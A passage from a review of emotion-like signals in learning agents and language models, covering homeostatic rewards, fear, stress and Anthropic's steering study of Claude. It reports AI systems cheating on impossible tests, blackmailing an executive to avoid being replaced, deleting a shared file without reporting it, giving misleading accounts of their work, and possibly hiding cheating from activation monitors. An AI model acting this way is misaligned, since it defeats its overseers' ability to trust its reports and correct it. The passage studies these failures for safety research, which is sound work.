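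Keramati and Gutkin also suggest that the rule keeps learners away from fatal extremes, because an agent that wanders off soon turns back and remembers the penalty. They started 100,000 simulated agents 30 units from the set point, and over 1,500 steps none went more than 61 units from it. That limit would not be safe for an agent that dies at 50 units. Their simulations show that the rule reproduces several habits of real animals, but do not test whether it makes a better artificial agent than other rewards do.

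Juechems and Summerfield propose in *Where does value come from?* that people also form set points for things such as money, health and moral worth. This theory of human choice would explain why people switch between goals instead of maximizing one. Juechems and Summerfield did not build an agent to test it.

In 2025, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested whether language models can pursue bounded goals, which meant keeping quantities near their targets over long runs. The models often managed this at first, but in some runs they began to maximize one quantity without limit and neglected the others, and they usually did not recover. This suggests that describing a bounded goal in a prompt may not be enough to keep an agent's behaviour bounded for long. It is not evidence against homeostatic rewards, because the models were not trained with them. The test would need to be repeated on today's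 models, which are more capable.

### How agents hack a bounded reward

An animal has to estimate a food's effects before digesting it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore calculate reward from taste, while the animal's internal state changes according to what the food contains. They use this to explain an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach.

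If the estimate is wrong, the limit on total reward disappears. Suppose the animal in the table finds a sweetener that tastes like 3 units of food and contains none. The first sip earns a reward of 2.47, and so does the next, because the animal is still just as hungry. Three sips earn 7.40, more than the animal would get from all the real food and water it needs. Keramati and Gutkin accept that their proof holds only while the estimates are right on average.

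An agent can also tamper with the measurement of its needs. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this in two small grid worlds where an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal or an object. The agents had needs for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive, which was the sum of their squares, started at 0.75. Some agents also had an action that set all three needs to zero.

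This action kept almost all agents from learning the task. In the first world, 71 of 80 agents learned the task without the action, and only 2 of 80 learned it with the action. In the second, all 20 agents learned it without the action, and none of 20 did with it. The agents used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and trained for two million steps.

Surprisingly, the agents could have earned more by finishing the task than by tampering alone. An agent that never finished could earn at most 0.75, however often it reset its needs. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each world and found that an agent could always earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and then finishing the task. The limit on reward therefore worked as intended, but the agents still failed. One likely reason is that after a reset, picking up the key did almost nothing to relieve their needs, so they lost the signal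 that would have led them to the door.

In the first world, 11 of 20 agents learned the task when given only its reward, compared with 1 of 20 when the agents also had needs they could reset. An engineer who can't protect such a signal from tampering may do better without it. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, the agents succeeded in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 did. A coding agent might do the equivalent of a reset by editing the file that records which tests have passed. A penalty would help only if the agent's developers could detect the edit.

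### Searching for useful drives

Metoyer designed the drives in that experiment. For a follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), Metoyer ran a search like those of Singh and colleagues and Niekum. Each candidate had four needs, one satisfied by seeing a new view, one by picking something up, one by dropping it, and one by opening or closing a door or opening a box. The search adjusted how much each need mattered, how far an event relieved it and how fast it came back. Two search methods together used 1,560 training runs.

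The table shows average success during training, with 20 runs for each entry. The search used the first task but not the second:

| Reward | Task used in the search | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.286 | 0.004 |
| Task and a novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.064 |
| Task and drives from the search | 0.837 | 0.457 |
| Task and hand-made drives | 0.903 | 0.768 |

The drives found by the search helped a great deal, even on a task that wasn't used to choose them. The hand-made drives did better still on that task, but Metoyer had tied them to picking up the key and opening the locked door. On another task, where the hand-made drives had no such help, they scored 0.073 and the drives from the search scored 0.349.

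When Metoyer added a free reset action to the first task, average success with the searched drives fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the score for task reward alone. The search had not included this action, so it had not selected for drives that could withstand it. An engineer who searches for a reward should include in the search the exploits that agents are likely to find later.

The winning drives were hardly like hunger, because only the need for new views came back within an episode. One pick-up, one drop and one door or box satisfied the other needs until the next episode. A need that does not return within an episode is the same as a one-time bonus for a subgoal, and the need for new views acts much like a novelty bonus.

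Pedro Sequeira and colleagues ran an earlier search for signals resembling emotional appraisals, which are judgements of what an event means for one's goals. Like Niekum, they bred formulas over many generations. Liu, Tan and colleagues report in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) that the evolved signals improved performance on several tasks. The signals also resembled dimensions that psychologists use, such as novelty, pleasantness and the ability to cope. This suggests that emotion-like signals can emerge without a designer specifying them. However, a formula that rewards unfamiliar places can also be described as a novelty bonus, without reference to psychology.

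### Fear of catastrophes

A deep Q-network, a common type of learning agent, learns from a store of recent experiences. Once it has learned to avoid a disaster, memories of the disaster drop out of the store, its value estimates drift, and it makes the same mistake again. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) point out in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that a large penalty doesn't solve this, because the agent forgets the penalty too.

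They added a second network that estimates F, the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It keeps a permanent store of the situations that came just before past catastrophes, and half of its training examples come from there. The agent then learns towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where Q is its value estimate for each action, s′ is the next situation, and λ sets the strength of the fear. In the first section's example, the far tree was worth 4.86 and the near tree 4. If λ is 5 and the animal puts the chance of a hawk attack on the open ground at 20%, a single penalty of 1 brings the far tree down to about 3.86, and the animal stays at the near tree.

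Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much fear can lower an agent's average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger zones, the loss is at most λε per step, where λ is the weight on the fear penalty. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01. If the best policy spends 40% of its time in danger zones, the limit rises to 0.2, which could be most of the available reward. This kind of fear therefore suits dangers that a good agent rarely needs to approach.

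They compared these agents with ordinary deep Q-networks on toy problems and on Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. On the toy problems, ordinary agents kept causing catastrophes for as long as they learned, while fearful agents learned to avoid them. Fear raised the score in Seaquest and Asteroids, and it also reduced the number of lost lives in Asteroids. The largest improvement came in Freeway. The fear model seemed to help only if it detected danger while the catastrophe could still be avoided.

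Unlike ordinary agents, fearful agents had a penalty for risk and a permanent memory of disasters. Lipton and colleagues explain the original failure in terms of memory, so an ordinary agent that never deleted its memories of catastrophes might do as well. The comparison with a standard agent doesn't rule this out. Later work, such as *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), still uses fear as a reward that the agent generates for itself.

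A fear model could help a coding agent avoid rare, serious errors, such as deleting a customer's database. It would help less with reward hacking, because the model learns from examples that someone has labelled as catastrophes, and a successful hack looks like good performance.

### Stress as a learning rate

*Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (Tiwari, 2025) uses three signals to adjust how a PPO agent learns, without changing the reward. Stress is a running average of unpleasant surprises, and it raises the learning rate. Curiosity measures how badly the agent predicts what will happen next. When curiosity falls below a set point, the agent is "bored" and acts more randomly. Confidence is high when value estimates are steady, and it limits how much the agent changes its behaviour in one update.

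The formula for the learning rate is

α = 0.0003 × (1 + 5 tanh(stress))

so the rate is 0.0003 without stress and can rise to at most six times that, or 0.0018.

In one test, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart. After 500 attempts, gravity rose from 9.8 to 30 and the pole became twice as heavy. In another, the agent searched a 20 × 20 maze with a reward only at the goal. Tiwari ran each agent five times:

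| Agent | Success in the maze | Success with the pole | Attempts needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.4% | 18.6% | Never recovered |
| PPO with a novelty bonus | 55.2% | 25.1% | More than 800 |
| PPO with the three signals | 88.7% | 76.5% | 45 |

The gains are large, but the pole test was not a fair comparison. By the time gravity changed, a fixed schedule had cut the ordinary agent's learning rate to 0.00001. The stressed agent's rate rose to 0.0018, 180 times as high. The ordinary agent failed because it had almost stopped learning, and a designer who expected the world to change would not have chosen that schedule. The recovery figure for the agent with a novelty bonus is also puzzling, since each test had 1,000 attempts and only 500 remained after the change.

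Tiwari also tried an agent without the stress signal, and it failed the pole test. This suggests that the higher learning rate mattered, but any other way of raising it might have worked too. After the agent with the signal recovered, its stress settled at about 4, where the formula gives almost the maximum learning rate, so from then on it learned like an ordinary agent with a constant rate of 0.0018. Tiwari did not compare it with such an agent, or with one that used a standard rule for raising the learning rate when errors increase.

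The idea is still reasonable for long tasks. An agent whose methods suddenly stop working should learn faster for a while, and stress measures something relevant to that. But as Tiwari acknowledges, stress would also rise in a world that is merely noisy, and the agent would then keep overreacting to chance. Tiwari also suggests, only as a proposal, that low confidence could prompt a language model to look something up instead of guessing.

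In *A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines*, Hernández-Marcos and Ros (2024) recorded rewards and value estimates from an agent that had already learned to land a simulated spacecraft. A program sorted these records into eight recurring patterns, which the researchers matched to labels such as optimism, concern and fear. The case study tested whether the patterns resembled emotions. The researchers also propose feeding such states back into an agent's decisions, but they did not test whether this improved landings.

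Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, average the size of an agent's last five prediction errors to show a human teacher when the agent has learned something. In five simulated runs of a cleaning task, this signal rose at events such as finding dirt. The researchers did not design the signal to help the agent learn, and they have not yet tested it with teachers.

### Changing which goal comes first

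Simon thought of emotion as a way to interrupt one goal for another. Liu and colleagues built an agent whose goals always compete, and a separate network sets their priorities. The agent lives on a 3 × 3 grid with a fruit tree and a box of batteries. It starts with 6 units of energy, and each action uses one unit. Collecting fruit earns achievement points, collecting a battery restores energy, and asking for help ends the game.

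The researchers first trained a controller to act well for any mixture of the two goals, such as 90% achievement and 10% energy. They then froze it and trained a second network to choose the mixture at each step. This network received a reward of 1 for every step the agent survived and nothing for fruit. They call its choices "emotional preferences". The table shows averages over 200,000 games:

| How the agent set its priorities | Steps survived | Fruit collected |
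|---|---|---|
| Energy first when energy is 3 or less | 11.81 | 1.47 |
| Always half and half (best fixed mixture) | 12.88 | 1.75 |
| Energy first while any batteries remain | 14.53 | 1.24 |
| Learned emotional preferences | 14.97 | 1.37 |
| No priorities, trained directly to survive | 16.00 | 0.09 |

Playing so many games gives a precise measurement of the trained agents, but it doesn't show how much the result would change if the researchers trained the agents again.

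The learned priorities beat the best fixed mixture by about two steps, or 16%, but beat the simple battery rule by only 3%. The network had mostly learned that same rule. In 93% of the situations where it gave full priority to achievement, no batteries were left. The rule most like hunger, to seek energy when it runs low, did worse than a fixed mixture. A designer who copies an emotion by intuition may therefore choose the wrong trigger for it.

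An agent trained directly to survive did best on survival, which was all that the priority network's reward measured. Liu and colleagues point out that their agent collected far more fruit, which they see as a sign of richer behaviour. But if the designer wants both fruit and survival, the fair comparison is with a single agent trained on both. In a larger version with a danger zone, the direct agent again survived longer (16.26 steps versus 14.81).

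Separate priorities may still be worth a small loss in performance, because people can read them. Supervisors of a coding agent could see that its priority had switched from correctness to finishing quickly and ask why. However, the displayed priorities might not stay accurate under heavy training.

### How common fair comparisons are

*Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2026) surveys 298 studies. About a third concerned recognizing people's emotions, and almost as many concerned expressing emotion in text, speech or faces. Another 25%, or about 75 studies, dealt with emotion inside the agent's own reasoning, and that group includes theories as well as experiments. Hernández-Marcos and Ros describe most research on creating emotions in machines as theoretical. Both sources suggest that fair comparisons are uncommon, though neither counts them.

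*Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a few numerical comparisons. Tagging events with emotion raised a memory system's accuracy from 46.1% to 51.1% on one set of emotional recordings and from 80.0% to 89.3% on another. A chatbot that chose memories partly by emotion matched its characters' full personality types 50% of the time, up from 37.5%. These tasks are about emotion or personality, so it isn't surprising that emotional information helps. The results give little evidence about whether emotion would help an agent repair a program. In an experiment on robot assembly, people found a robot that apologized and showed emotion more personable, but the work took longer.

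### Is emotion only a label?

A sceptic can accept every gain in this section and still deny that emotion had anything to do with it. If a programmer renamed "fear" to "risk penalty" and "stress" to "error average", the agents would behave exactly as before. Engineers already knew most of these methods:

| Emotional name | Plain description | Rival agent that would test the difference |
|---|---|---|
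| Hunger and thirst | Diminishing returns, with bonuses for subgoals | One that earns each bonus once and has no needs |
| Fear | A penalty for risk and a permanent memory of disasters | One that never deletes disasters from its memory |
| Stress | A learning rate that rises with errors | One with a high fixed rate or a standard adaptive rule |
| Curiosity | More random actions in familiar places | One with a well-tuned novelty bonus |
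| Emotional preferences | One network choosing goals for another | One trained on all the goals together |

Homeostatic agents are cautious because their reward rises more and more slowly as an outcome gets larger. Keramati and Gutkin note that economists have long treated this pattern as equivalent to risk aversion.

Metoyer ran a version of the first comparison. Homeostatic needs gave no further benefit for exploration once the controls also had rewards for useful subgoals, which supports the sceptic's view in this case.

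Emotions in animals may be nothing more than these methods, which would make the name accurate, but an accurate name doesn't help an engineer who already has the methods. Emotion theory is useful to engineers only if it leads them to try something they otherwise wouldn't have. The best candidate is coordination. Tooby and Cosmides think an emotion changes attention, memory and goals together, whereas engineers usually adjust such settings separately. Tiwari's agent also adjusts its settings separately, with stress, curiosity and confidence each controlling one. So its success, even if a fairer test confirmed it, wouldn't show that coordination helps.

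Scheutz argues in *The Evolution of Affective States and Social Control* that to learn why emotion evolved, researchers must make emotional agents compete with agents that control their behaviour in other ways. Testing each kind separately is not enough, because a kind that does well by itself may do badly in a mixed group.

In Scheutz's simulations, agents needed food and water, avoided collisions and had offspring with small random changes. They began with fixed reactions. Over 20 runs in each condition, the most common change was a "hunger" state that made agents pursue food more strongly when short of energy. In about a third of cases, they also evolved something like fear of obstacles and of each other.

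Some agents could also sense how afraid another agent was, and stood their ground over food when the other was more afraid. In groups of their own kind, they did about as well as agents without this ability. In mixed groups they did significantly better, so testing each kind separately would have missed the advantage. But both kinds were emotional agents, and the experiment did not include the comparison needed for Scheutz's argument, which is with agents that plan ahead without emotions.

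To test coordination, a researcher could build an agent in which one stress signal changes the learning rate, exploration and goal priorities together. It would need three rivals:

| Rival | What the stressed agent would show by doing better |
|---|---|
| The same agent with the best fixed settings | Changing the settings helps |
| The same agent with a stress signal recorded from another run | The changes have to come at the right moments |
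| The same agent with a separate trigger for each setting | One shared signal works better than several |

Only the last result would support the claim that emotion theory adds something. The second rival is useful because its settings change as often and as widely as the stressed agent's, but at the wrong times. Every agent should get the same amount of tuning, since a well-tuned new method will often beat a poorly tuned old one. The researcher should then test the agents on tasks not used in the tuning, with at least 20 runs each and predictions written down in advance, as Metoyer did. Some of the tasks should include a way to cheat, and agents that will work alongside others should also be tested in groups that include their rivals.

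A shared signal should help most when one event calls for several changes at once. When a hawk appears, for example, an animal should stop eating, watch the sky and remember the place. If an agent's problems usually call for one change at a time, separate triggers should work just as well and be easier to repair.

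## Emotion representations in language models and their effect on cheating

The agents in the previous section had emotion-like signals because researchers built them in or searched for them. Language models form something similar just by learning to predict human writing. In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of such signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing these signals made the model cheat more or less often on programming tasks.

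### Finding a direction for each emotion

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, and uses them to predict the next token. A desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, so a model that represents the character's emotion can predict a story better. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotion.

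They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every word, or about 205,000 stories in all. They then fed the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. The direction for an emotion is

direction = average over stories about that emotion − average over stories about all the emotions

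Suppose a model had only two internal numbers, which averaged (5, 2) on desperate stories and (3, 3) on all the stories. The "desperate" direction would be the difference, (2, −1). A passage activates this direction strongly if the model's numbers for that passage point the same way. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the direction to its internal numbers while it runs. Adding half of it to (3, 3) gives (4, 2.5). Sofroniew and colleagues also removed patterns that varied in emotionally neutral text, because those patterns probably reflected something other than emotion.

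A direction found in this way might respond only to emotional words, so the researchers tested it on situations that did not name the emotion. A message from someone with no savings and an eviction notice activated "desperate". They also compared prompts that differed only in one number. When a user reported taking a painkiller, a larger dose activated "afraid" more and "calm" less. Even when the user felt great and wanted more pills, "terrified" was more active for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, so the direction was responding to the danger rather than the user's mood.

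The axis along which the directions differ most matches people's ratings of valence (a correlation of 0.81), and the next axis matches their ratings of arousal, or intensity (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, because the emotion words alone might produce a similar arrangement. Steering provides stronger evidence.

### Steering the model's preferences

The researchers described 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders. They converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that more strongly activated the model's representation of "blissful" tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that more strongly activated its representation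 of "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74).

They then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" direction raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, it would now choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% of the time with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the directions that went with high scores in the first experiment also tended to raise scores when added (a correlation of 0.85).

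So the directions affect the model's choices. However, the model chose between descriptions of activities and did not carry any of them out, and the patients with brain damage showed that what someone says can differ from what they do.

### Cheating on tasks with no honest solution

The next experiment tested the model's behavior on programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes one in which the model had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. After more failures, it found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and used a shortcut that relied on it.

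If the numbers in every test list are evenly spaced, a program can cheat by multiplying the average of the first and last numbers by the length of the list. This passes every test but gives the wrong sum for most other lists. For 3, 5, 7, 9 it gives 6 × 4 = 24, which is correct. For 3, 5, 7, 100 it gives 206, but the true sum is 115.

The "desperate" direction was barely active during the first attempt. Its activity rose after each failure, jumped when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat passed the tests.

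To test whether desperation affected the model's behaviour or was only a by-product of failure, the researchers steered the model on a set of similar tasks. Steering toward "desperate" made it cheat more often, and steering toward "calm" made it cheat less. According to *The Method Actors*, an essay about the study, "desperate" steering raised the cheating rate from 5% to nearly 70%. The essay describes 5% as the normal rate, but it may be the rate when the researchers steered away from desperation, in which case the increase over the normal rate was smaller.

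The model's written reasoning did not always reveal changes to its emotion representations. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated with obvious emotion, writing outbursts in capitals and "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" When they added "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but the reasoning was sometimes orderly and showed no sign of emotion. This may be because human writing contains many desperate people who hide it, so a model can learn to connect desperation with cutting corners without connecting it to a desperate tone. A supervisor who read only the reasoning could have missed the problem.

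An agent that follows Simon's rule of discouragement gives up on a goal after enough failures. In this experiment, the desperation signal also grew with failure, but it led the model to cheat. The experiment can't show whether desperation makes the model try harder at honest work, because honest work could not succeed in these tasks.

### Blackmail, anger and nervousness

The researchers also steered the model while it managed email at a fictional company. It learned that another AI system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of trials across a set of such scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 72% when the researchers increased desperation and suppressed calm, and fell to 0% when they steered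 the other way. The released version rarely uses blackmail.

Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderately increasing the "angry" representation led to more blackmail, but with a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to blackmail with. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because nervousness had made the model hesitate. Fear prevents some harmful acts in people and animals too. A developer therefore cannot make a model safer just by reducing every unpleasant emotion.

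### Representations that last only as long as the passage

An animal's emotion outlasts the event that caused it, but the emotion directions in Claude mostly represent the emotion relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. If the model writes a story, they represent the character's emotions, and may return to representing the assistant's when the story ends.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would express, such as one from a user cheerfully ignoring chest pains. Activity at the end of the user's message was barely correlated with activity just before the reply (0.11). Activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content better than activity at the end of the message did (0.87 against 0.59).

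The researchers found no activity that continuously stored an emotional state for the assistant, but a language model can use earlier text, which can have a similar effect. In one test, a user said that a marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in identical words. The later stages of the model's processing of the party description still differed between the two versions.

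This suggests that "desperate" activity rises during a failing task because the record of failed attempts gets longer and the model rereads it at every step. If so, deleting the failed attempts from the record, or replacing them with a short neutral summary, should reduce the activity. This option isn't available for calming a frightened animal. Without the failed attempts, the agent might repeat its mistakes, so the summary would have to keep what it had learned. An engineer could easily test this without access to the model's activations, by counting how often the agent cheats with each kind of record.

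### A control signal or a model of people?

Fear presumably persisted through evolution because frightened animals survived more often, but a language model's representation of fear arose because it helped the model predict text. Training on human writing rewarded the model for knowing what desperate people do, whether or not it is wise. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. On this view, Claude cheats when desperate because desperate people in its training text often cut corners.

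Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the emotion representations could have adapted during later training to guide the assistant's actions, as emotions help to guide people. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, later training increased the activity of "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and reduced that of "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". But these changes do not show that the new pattern helps the model do its job.

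In a case described in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions*, the "desperate" direction looks more like a useful control signal. It became active when Claude had used up much of its computing budget, and the model then decided to work more efficiently. An animal low on energy does something similar. However, nobody steered the model, so it may have become more efficient only because it had read how much budget was left. Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago found in *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (October 2026) that steering a security-testing agent towards either calm or desperation slightly improved its results, which suggests that "desperate" is not harmful in every setting.

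Researchers could answer the question by comparing a model before and after it learns by trial and error on long tasks. If this training strengthened the effect of the "desperate" direction on the model's choices, and removing the direction then lowered the model's reward, the direction would be working as a control signal. It would help the model earn reward, but that might not be what the developer wanted. If cheating had earned high scores, for example, training could have strengthened the link between desperation and cheating.

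Goldenberg and Gross do not think the study found functional emotions. They argue that emotions have two functions: interpreting a situation in context, and reorganizing attention, speed and motivation in response. On the first function, they accept that Claude responds flexibly to what a situation means, but object that the study found one consistent direction for each emotion, whereas brain scans of people show different patterns for different instances of the same emotion. They think Claude has learned what emotion words mean, which is not the same as having the states those words describe.

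This objection is weaker than it looks, because the method averages 1,200 stories for each emotion and would give one direction per emotion even if every story produced a different pattern. The study therefore doesn't show how much individual instances of an emotion vary.

On the second function, Goldenberg and Gross point out that the structure of the model's computation is the same for every token, so fear cannot speed up some parts of it. The model does differ from an animal in this way. But which earlier words the model draws on depends on its activations, and it can write more or less reasoning before it acts. Steering could change both. Researchers could test for the reorganization Goldenberg and Gross have in mind by steering the model toward "afraid" and measuring whether it relies on fewer parts of the text and decides after less reasoning.

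Steering changed the cheating rate whether or not "emotion" is the right name for the direction, so an engineer who only wants to prevent cheating doesn't need to settle the question. The name matters more to someone who hopes to learn about animals. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, from Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in these models can teach us about emotional computations in brains. A model that copied human behaviour from text would act like a person under stress even if human emotions had evolved for no purpose, so its behaviour is not evidence that emotions evolved as control signals.

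Sutskever wondered whether models might learn from human text whatever the brain-damaged patient he described had lost. They do seem to learn something that affects their choices, but in the cheating experiments it made those choices worse.

### Do other models have the same directions?

Other researchers have found emotion directions in many models, but they have mostly replicated the study's least surprising findings. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) examined two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with only nine stories per emotion. The main axis again matched human ratings of valence, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. The match with arousal was weaker and depended on which model wrote the stories, reaching 0.45 with Gemma's stories but no more than about 0.21 with Apertus's.

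Van der Ben and colleagues also found valence at different stages of processing in the two models. It appeared only in the second half in Apertus, but appeared early and then faded in Gemma. A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor built for one model will work at the same place in another. The researchers did not test steering.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) covers nine models and reports that steering changed the text at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Steering also had side effects. Qwen, a multilingual model, began to produce Chinese, and a version of Gemma produced emoji, which shows that a direction can encode more than the emotion it is named after.

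The closest reproduction is *Gemotions*, a project on Google's larger Gemma 4 31B. It followed Anthropic's method with 171,000 stories and again found that valence was the main axis. It also repeated the blackmail test, with 100 trials in each condition:

| Steering | Trials with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Calm subtracted | 91% |
| Desperation added | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| Calm added | 82% |

The project concludes that emotion directions influence the model's behaviour, and the order of its results fits Anthropic's, but the differences are too small to be firm evidence. With 100 trials, the 3-point increase from desperation could easily be chance, and the largest gap, between 91% and 82%, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model already blackmailed in 86% of trials, which left little room for an increase. The project did not test cheating on programming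 tasks, so it does not confirm Anthropic's most practical result.

### Desperation, or a task that is going badly

A later study tested cheating directly and found a more effective direction. *Breaking Bad* (2026), from November, compares desperation with "task badness", a direction for work that is going badly. The researchers steered an agent away from each direction at the same strength:

| Direction the researchers steered away from | Cheating rate |
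|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| A hard task that is making progress | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

The "hard task" row is a control for difficulty. Steering away from the "hard task" direction cut cheating by 20 points, compared with 33 for desperation, so part of desperation's effect may come from a representation of difficulty in general. Steering away from task badness cut cheating by 58 points. Adding the desperation direction increased cheating about as much as adding the task badness direction.

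The researchers split task badness into a mood component and a component for the state of the task. The mood component alone reduced cheating more than desperation did, which suggests that a blend of emotions is involved and that the model does more than track failure the way a value function does. Anthropic found desperation because it started with a list of emotion words, but what drives an agent to cheat need not match any single word on such a list.

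This gives developers a reason to search for directions by their effect on behaviour. It also fits the earlier argument that an agent needs to tell different kinds of setback apart. However, steering away from task badness could stop the agent from recognising that it has failed. It might then cheat less but also not report the failure. The cheating rate alone would not reveal this, so a test should also count honest reports of failure.

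### How often models cheat now

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is no longer a leading model, and cheating rates now vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had average cheating rates of 0.8% and 1.1% over 25 scenarios, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen averaged 8.0% and 18.6%.

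Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Models cheat much more on tasks that have no honest solution. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of 120 attempts at such tasks. When the researchers described dilemmas to the same model and asked what it would do, it never endorsed a shortcut. Three models in the study cheated 264 times, and they clearly explained to the user in only 72 of these cases (27%) that the task's requirements conflicted. So developers can't rely on an agent to predict whether it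 will cheat, and often can't rely on its report afterwards.

We can't tell from these rates why the models cheated, and desperation is unlikely to be the only reason. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

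Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record). An agent can copy a successful method without having failed at anything, so a calmer response to failure may do little to stop cheating from spreading this way. Vaid's results suggest that developers should also keep cheats out of the records that agents share.

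### Monitoring the signal

Anthropic proposes monitoring emotion representations while a model is being trained or used. A sudden rise in representations of desperation or panic could prompt a closer look at the model's output. Such a monitor might catch kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to list, because desperation can arise in many situations. It could also catch misbehaviour when the model's written reasoning looks calm.

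*Breaking Bad* gives an idea of how well this might work. It compared 48 runs in which the agent cheated with 48 in which it did not, and measured how much each direction rose in the last few turns before the first cheat. In a random pair with one run of each kind, the mood component rises more in the cheating run about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A signal of that quality might flag 70% of cheating runs and 25% of honest ones. Suppose a company uses it to monitor 1,000 runs of an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time. The monitor would flag about 6 of the 8 cheating runs and 248 honest ones, so only about one flag in 40 would be correct. With an agent that cheats 18.6% of the time, it would flag about 130 cheating runs and 204 honest ones. Even in the first case, the monitor could be useful as a first filter, because the company would need to check only a quarter of the runs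 to find most of the cheating.

A live monitor would probably do worse than this. The researchers knew when each cheat began and measured the rise just before it, while a live monitor would have to check every turn, giving it more chances to raise a false alarm. A monitor for desperation would also miss an agent that cheats without any sign of distress, for example by copying a teammate.

### Training calmer responses to failure

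Anthropic also suggests changing how models respond to failure. Developers could teach a model not to associate failed tests with desperation, or strengthen its representations of calm. They could also choose training text with more examples of people who stay resilient under pressure, since the model seems to learn most of its emotional patterns in early training. The steering results make it plausible that these changes would reduce cheating, but steering changes a model only while it runs, and the study did not test whether a model trained to be calmer cheats less.

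Making an agent calm would not remove its incentive to cheat. If an honest report of failure still earns no reward, as in the earlier example of the agent stuck at nine tests, further training will favour cheating whether the agent is calm or desperate. Even if calm made the agent cheat less at first, training could weaken the calm or teach the agent to cheat while calm.

Anthropic warns that penalizing emotional outbursts in a model's reasoning may teach the model to hide the underlying representations without removing them, and that the habit of hiding could spread to other behaviour. The risk is serious because, in the experiment, steering toward "desperate" could already make the model cheat while its reasoning looked calm. Penalizing outbursts would make such cases more common and remove the cases where an outburst makes the cheating easy to notice.

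The same problem could affect a monitor that reads activations. If developers penalized the model whenever its "desperate" activity rose, training could produce cheating that did not use that direction, and the monitor would no longer detect it. As with the mood signal described earlier, keeping the monitor's readings out of training is safer. Developers can instead use them to find faulty tasks. If many runs show rising "desperate" activity on the same task, its tests may be impossible to pass, and a developer can repair them before the model learns to cheat.

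## Human social feelings as a model for reward functions

Human brains learn from reward, yet most people lie and steal far less than they could get away with, and many keep promises and help strangers even when nobody would find out if they didn't. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks this is a clue to how developers should write reward functions.

### Byrnes's argument

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes reasons roughly as follows:

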